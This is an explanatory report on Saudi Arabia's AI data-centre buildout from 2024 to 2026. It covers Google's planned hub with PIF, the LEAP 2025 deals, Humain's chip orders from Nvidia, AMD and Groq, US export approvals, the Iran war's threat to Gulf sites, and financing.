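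Aramco says it already uses AI to "maximize our access" to new oil deposits, though it has not said that it will be a customer of the hub. On the narrow reading of Google's 2020 pledge, the company promised only not to write drilling software itself, so Aramco's engineers could rent the hub's chips and build their own model on Vertex AI without Google breaking the pledge. On the broader reading, selling Aramco access to Vertex AI would itself be a breach. A Google spokesperson, Chrissy Moy, told Hiar that the deal "comports" with the pledge and is consistent with the company's climate commitments. She is probably right about the pledge on the narrow reading, but the pledge would then cover too little to show how customers will use the hub.

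Google Cloud has also defended its oil contracts as a way to help producers cut emissions, for instance by finding methane leaks. The Intercept (2023) reported the objection that this work may help Aramco argue for repairing pipelines that the world needs to retire.

Google's climate commitment is harder to reconcile with the hub. In 2021 Google set a goal of halving its emissions by 2030, but by late 2024 they had risen by 3.5 million tonnes, more than 30 per cent, partly because of AI. Running a 200-megawatt site constantly on a grid that burns mostly gas and oil would emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Google and PIF mentioned only "the prospect" of renewable energy for the hub. Google buys enough renewable power each year to match its total electricity use, which can offset a Saudi site on paper while the site still draws on gas and oil at night.

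### The hub in 2026

Google and PIF do not appear to have announced any approval, construction work or spending on the hub since May 2025. Neither has published how much of the $10 billion it has paid.

Google's technical documentation gives some indirect evidence about the hub. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*, as of March 2026, lists every location where customers can rent TPUs, and none is in Saudi Arabia. A second Google Cloud table, from February, includes a site in Santiago, Chile, but none in the Middle East. The newest generation, Ironwood, was available only in Iowa. Customers therefore could not rent TPUs, the chips Google had promised for the hub, in Dammam in early 2026. Google might still have installed GPUs there, or TPUs for its own services, which these lists would not necessarily include. Google Cloud's *Locations for machine learning services* lists Vertex AI in Dammam,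 but that service predates the hub.

Cloud companies often say little about a site while they are building it, so the lack of news about the hub does not necessarily mean the project is in trouble. Google took almost three years to open its first Dammam region after signing with Aramco. At the same pace, the hub, agreed in October 2024, would open in the autumn of 2027.

War has since made the location riskier. Dammam is about 50 kilometres from Bahrain's capital, and on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. At the end of that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies, including Google, as "legitimate targets", according to Invezz's *Iran tensions expose fragility of Gulf’s Big Tech infrastructure bet* (2026). In July the Guards announced another strike on Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, which The New Arab's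 *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) describes as a threat to data-centre investment across the Gulf.

Google and PIF have not blamed the war for any delay, and the war has not stopped every similar project. At the end of August, Amazon was still preparing to launch a Saudi cloud region before the end of the year, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

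## From the LEAP 2025 announcements to the May 2025 deals

The $1.5 billion for Groq was about a tenth of the sum that the communications ministry announced on the first day of LEAP 2025. MCIT put the total at more than $14.9 billion and listed ten projects, six of them with a price:

| Companies | Project | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alat and Lenovo | Manufacturing centre and regional headquarters | $2 billion |
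| Groq and Aramco Digital | AI cloud computing | $1.5 billion |
| Salesforce | Expansion of its Hyperforce cloud platform | $500 million |
| Databricks | Data and AI services for developers | $300 million |
| Tencent Cloud | Its first Middle Eastern cloud region | $150 million |
| SambaNova | AI infrastructure | $140 million |
| Google | AI hub | None given |
| KKR and Gulf Data Hub | Data centres of up to 300 megawatts | None given |
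| Qualcomm | ALLaM on its AI cloud, and an "AI PC" | None given |
| Alibaba Cloud | Training programme | None given |

The six prices add up to $4.59 billion, which leaves about $10.3 billion unexplained. A training programme and a language model on an existing cloud are very unlikely to account for billions, so most of the rest must be for Google's hub, the KKR data centres or projects that the ministry left off its list, which it presented as only a selection.

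Three months later, Google and PIF gave a figure of $10 billion for the hub, which would fill the gap almost exactly but leave only about $300 million for the KKR project. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs $1 billion to build, so the KKR project's 300 megawatts might cost $3 billion, excluding chips. With $10 billion for the hub and $3 billion for the KKR project, the announcements would add up to about $17.6 billion, well above the ministry's total. The match with Google's later figure may therefore be a coincidence.

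Some of the listed deals had been announced earlier. Google and PIF had announced the hub in October 2024, and Lenovo had announced its $2 billion deal with Alat, a manufacturing company that PIF owns, in May 2024. Alat was to buy convertible bonds from Lenovo, so that money went from the Saudi state to a Chinese company. Salesforce and Tencent, by contrast, promised to spend their own money in the kingdom. The $14.9 billion is therefore not a measure of foreign investment. Without Lenovo, the deals with a stated value come to $2.59 billion, and the Groq deal accounts for more than half of that.

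### Humain and the Riyadh forum

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain on 12 May 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and Humain signed its main American deals that week. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand GPUs. The first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. AMD and Humain planned to invest $10 billion for another 500 megawatts (Fortune, 2025). Amazon and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion on an "AI Zone".

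Amazon's zone is separate from its ordinary Saudi cloud region, but the two are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same price. Amazon announced the region in March 2024, at $5.3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

Nvidia's figure of 18,000 chips could also be misread, because the company sometimes uses "GB300" for a module with two GPUs, and 18,000 modules would hold 36,000 GPUs. EnterpriseAM reported that the chips would go into a 50-megawatt data centre, which allows about 2.8 kilowatts for each. That is right for one GPU with its share of cooling and networking, but too little for two.

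The White House counted the deals differently from the companies. The $600 billion headline figure was a Saudi promise to invest in the United States, but the priced items in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) total only about $283 billion. Half of that is an arms sale, which is an American export. The White House did not name Humain, Nvidia, Amazon or Groq. It listed Google, Salesforce, AMD, Oracle, Uber and the Saudi company DataVolt as a single item worth $80 billion "in both countries", with no breakdown.

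Google and Salesforce had both been on the LEAP list. The White House probably counted the Google hub, though its $10 billion price was new that day. It may also have counted Salesforce's $500 million again, but that would be less than 1 per cent of the line, so little if any of the LEAP money was counted twice. Double counting is a more serious concern with DataVolt, which also has its own $20 billion line. The White House attributed the package to four months of momentum, a period that includes LEAP.

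### What carried over and what changed

Amin is the clearest link between the two rounds of deals. He ran Aramco Digital when it chose Groq, and he took the partnership to Humain. Semafor reported that by late 2025 Humain and Groq were jointly hosting what they called the world's largest inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries. *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs* (Ismail, 2025) reported that Amin described Humain's first delivery of Nvidia chips as building on the Groq deployment.

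Aramco, his former employer and Groq's original Saudi partner, agreed in October 2025 to take a minority stake in Humain and completed the purchase about a year later. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), Aramco got 49 per cent for $2.6 billion in cash and some of its AI and digital assets. PIF, Google's original Saudi partner, kept the other 51 per cent.

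Humain also kept Groq's plan to sell computing abroad, to a market of about the same size. Groq spoke of 4 billion people, and Amin gave about 4.5 billion for a later venture with AMD and the networking company Cisco, according to The Star's *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). Humain chose Dammam and Riyadh for its first data centres but has since put its bigger sites elsewhere. In September 2026 Humain and DataVolt began work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

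At the launch, Amin set targets on a new scale, with 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. The 2030 target is about 35 times the capacity of Groq's whole network in August 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that he estimated the cost at $77 billion. That is under $12 billion per gigawatt for the 2034 target, so the estimate must leave out most of the chips.

Nvidia was not on the ministry's LEAP list, but three months later it had the central deal. Humain kept buying from Nvidia's rivals, too. By October 2025, Qualcomm, which had offered little more at LEAP than to host ALLaM, was planning 200 megawatts with Humain, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*.

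President Trump's support changed the politics of the deals. Groq had dealt with Washington like any other licence applicant, while Humain's suppliers announced their deals during Trump's visit in May 2025. The crown prince went to Washington that November, and the White House presented a new set of agreements as building on the May visit in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that month.

Chinese companies were prominent at LEAP but missing from the May announcements. Lenovo, Tencent and Alibaba were on the ministry's list, and the first two accounted for $2.15 billion, nearly half of the priced total. Aramco had also promoted its use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The absence of Chinese companies in May proves little by itself, because the forum was for American business. Humain's choices are better evidence, and they suggest that Saudi Arabia has accepted American hardware without giving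 up Chinese software. The chips Humain has announced all come from American companies, but Martin writes in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* that Humain wants to be neutral ground for open models, outside the rivalry between the United States and China.

### 19,000 Groq chips and 18,000 Nvidia chips

Groq's first Dammam cluster and Humain's first Nvidia order had almost the same number of chips, but the machines were very different. Multiplying the makers' published figures for one chip by the number of chips gives this:

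| | Groq cluster | Nvidia order |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 19,000 LPUs | 18,000 GB300 GPUs |
| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 14 quintillion | 90 quintillion |
| Fast memory | 4.4 terabytes | About 5,200 terabytes |
| Memory read each second | 1.5 million terabytes | 144,000 terabytes |

The Nvidia order had a little over six times the peak performance of Groq's cluster, though the comparison is rough because Groq's figure is for whole numbers and Nvidia's is for floating-point numbers. The Nvidia order also had more than a thousand times as much memory, so it, unlike Groq's cluster, could train a very capable model.

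Groq's chips read memory ten times as fast as GPUs, which is why they can answer a single user so quickly. GPU operators make up for slower memory by answering many users with each reading of the weights, which increases total output but makes each user wait longer. Peak performance figures don't reflect these differences, and they are calculated as if every chip were always busy, which never happens.

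The 18,000 GB300s alone would have exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for Saudi Arabia, as measured by the performance score in US export rules. But in May 2025 Groq's chips were already serving customers, and Humain did not yet have a licence to import Nvidia's.

### The dispute over selling chips to the kingdom

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* officially justifies the sales as promoting American dominance in AI. Mohammed Soliman, the analyst who described the terms of the Google hub, calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, treats the approvals as a central part of it. The idea is that a country whose data centres run on American chips will keep buying them and have a reason to accept Washington's conditions.

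There is some evidence for this in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), where Soliman says that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for easier access to American chips. But the leverage may weaken as the deals grow. An administration that presents chip sales as a triumph for American industry will find it awkward to stop them, and American companies with Saudi data centres would lobby against a halt.

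The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023 that chips could be diverted to China when it extended its controls to Saudi Arabia. Fortune raised the kingdom's Chinese ties again in November 2025 and mentioned Aramco's use of DeepSeek. That use is weak evidence of diversion, since anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and run them without sending chips or data to China. The risk of physical diversion also seems manageable, because GB300s come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs that weigh more than a tonne, and the Commerce Department made its approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

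A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Riyadh through an intermediary, which would be harder to police than smuggling, and Humain's whole plan is to sell computing to foreigners. Whether the conditions address this depends on what Humain must report about its customers, and the department did not publish those details.

The other objection is that AI makes it easier for the Saudi government to watch and punish its critics. The Stack, a technology news site, responded to the 18,000-chip order by recalling that Saudi agents murdered the dissident journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in 2018. A defender of the sales could answer that the Saudi state was able to watch and punish critics long before it had GPUs, and that most of Humain's customers will want ordinary business services. Saudi law also requires companies to keep personal and financial data in the country,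 as The Decoder points out, so banks and shops need local machines whatever the government does.

That reply is right about most of the demand but doesn't answer the objection. Humain is state-owned and already works for the government. The commerce ministry uses its cloud to process cases faster and strengthen regulatory compliance, according to Middle East AI News. This is harmless as far as anyone knows, but the interior ministry could rent the same chips. In its statement, the US Commerce Department mentions security and reporting but not surveillance or human rights, so the United States is not obviously using its leverage, however large, to address either.

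### Delivery by late 2026

In August 2025 Amin expected to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts, according to Capacity (2025). He called the remaining steps towards US approval "formalities". Almost three months later, on 19 November, the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

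The November approval gave Humain nearly twice as many chips as its first order, but the company's plans had grown much faster. It now wanted up to 600,000 Nvidia units within three years, spread over Saudi Arabia and the United States. Amazon was to run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in its Riyadh zone, and Elon Musk's xAI was to be the main user of a site of more than 500 megawatts. The November approval covered less than 6 per cent of the 600,000, although the chips for American sites need no export licence and Amazon may obtain its own for Riyadh.

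Humain received its first Nvidia shipment at the end of December 2025. Amin did not give its size but said, with less than three days left in the year, that he wanted the chips running before the New Year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Humain publicly launched its Nvidia cloud in September 2026, with government and business customers already using it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The cloud runs on B300 servers, not the GB300 racks in the original order. Humain does not appear to have announced that the 18,000-chip supercomputer is finished.

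AMD delivered a working cluster but missed its schedule. In November 2025, AMD (2025) planned a first phase of 100 megawatts using its new MI450 chips, through the joint venture with Humain and Cisco, which was to start operating in 2026. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that a cluster was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad, but it used the older MI355X chips. The next phase had grown to as much as 250 megawatts and been delayed to the second half of 2027.

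Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called the live site the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States. Amin said Humain would install 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Each MI355X can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 13,000 would need up to about 18 megawatts, plus power for cooling and the rest of the servers.

On the Nvidia side, Humain announced up to 84 more megawatts in October 2026. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) breaks this down:

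- 14 megawatts of B300s, about 6,000 GPUs, from the last quarter of 2026
- 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, for Humain's own cloud in July or August 2027
- 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin for an unnamed American customer by June 2027

The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain has not published its total working capacity, but the AMD and Nvidia plans suggest a few tens of megawatts at the end of 2026, well short of the 100 megawatts Amin had hoped for by the summer. His 2025 statement that Humain had sold out all its capacity, including what was under construction, therefore probably referred to a fairly small amount.

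Humain was still looking for a builder for its 100-megawatt Riyadh site in October 2026, according to MEED. Hancock reported that Humain told Bloomberg the war with Iran had not delayed its timetable. By November, Humain had raised its 2030 target from 1.9 gigawatts to 3 gigawatts, more than six times the combined capacity of all data centres in the kingdom in early 2026, which Hancock gives as 467 megawatts.

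Financing is much smaller so far. On 8 November Humain signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund for up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million is for GPUs to fill about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), though at usual prices it would pay for only part of them. The larger loan, up to $373 million, is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Groq had blamed a lack of data-centre capacity for its lower revenue forecast in 2025.
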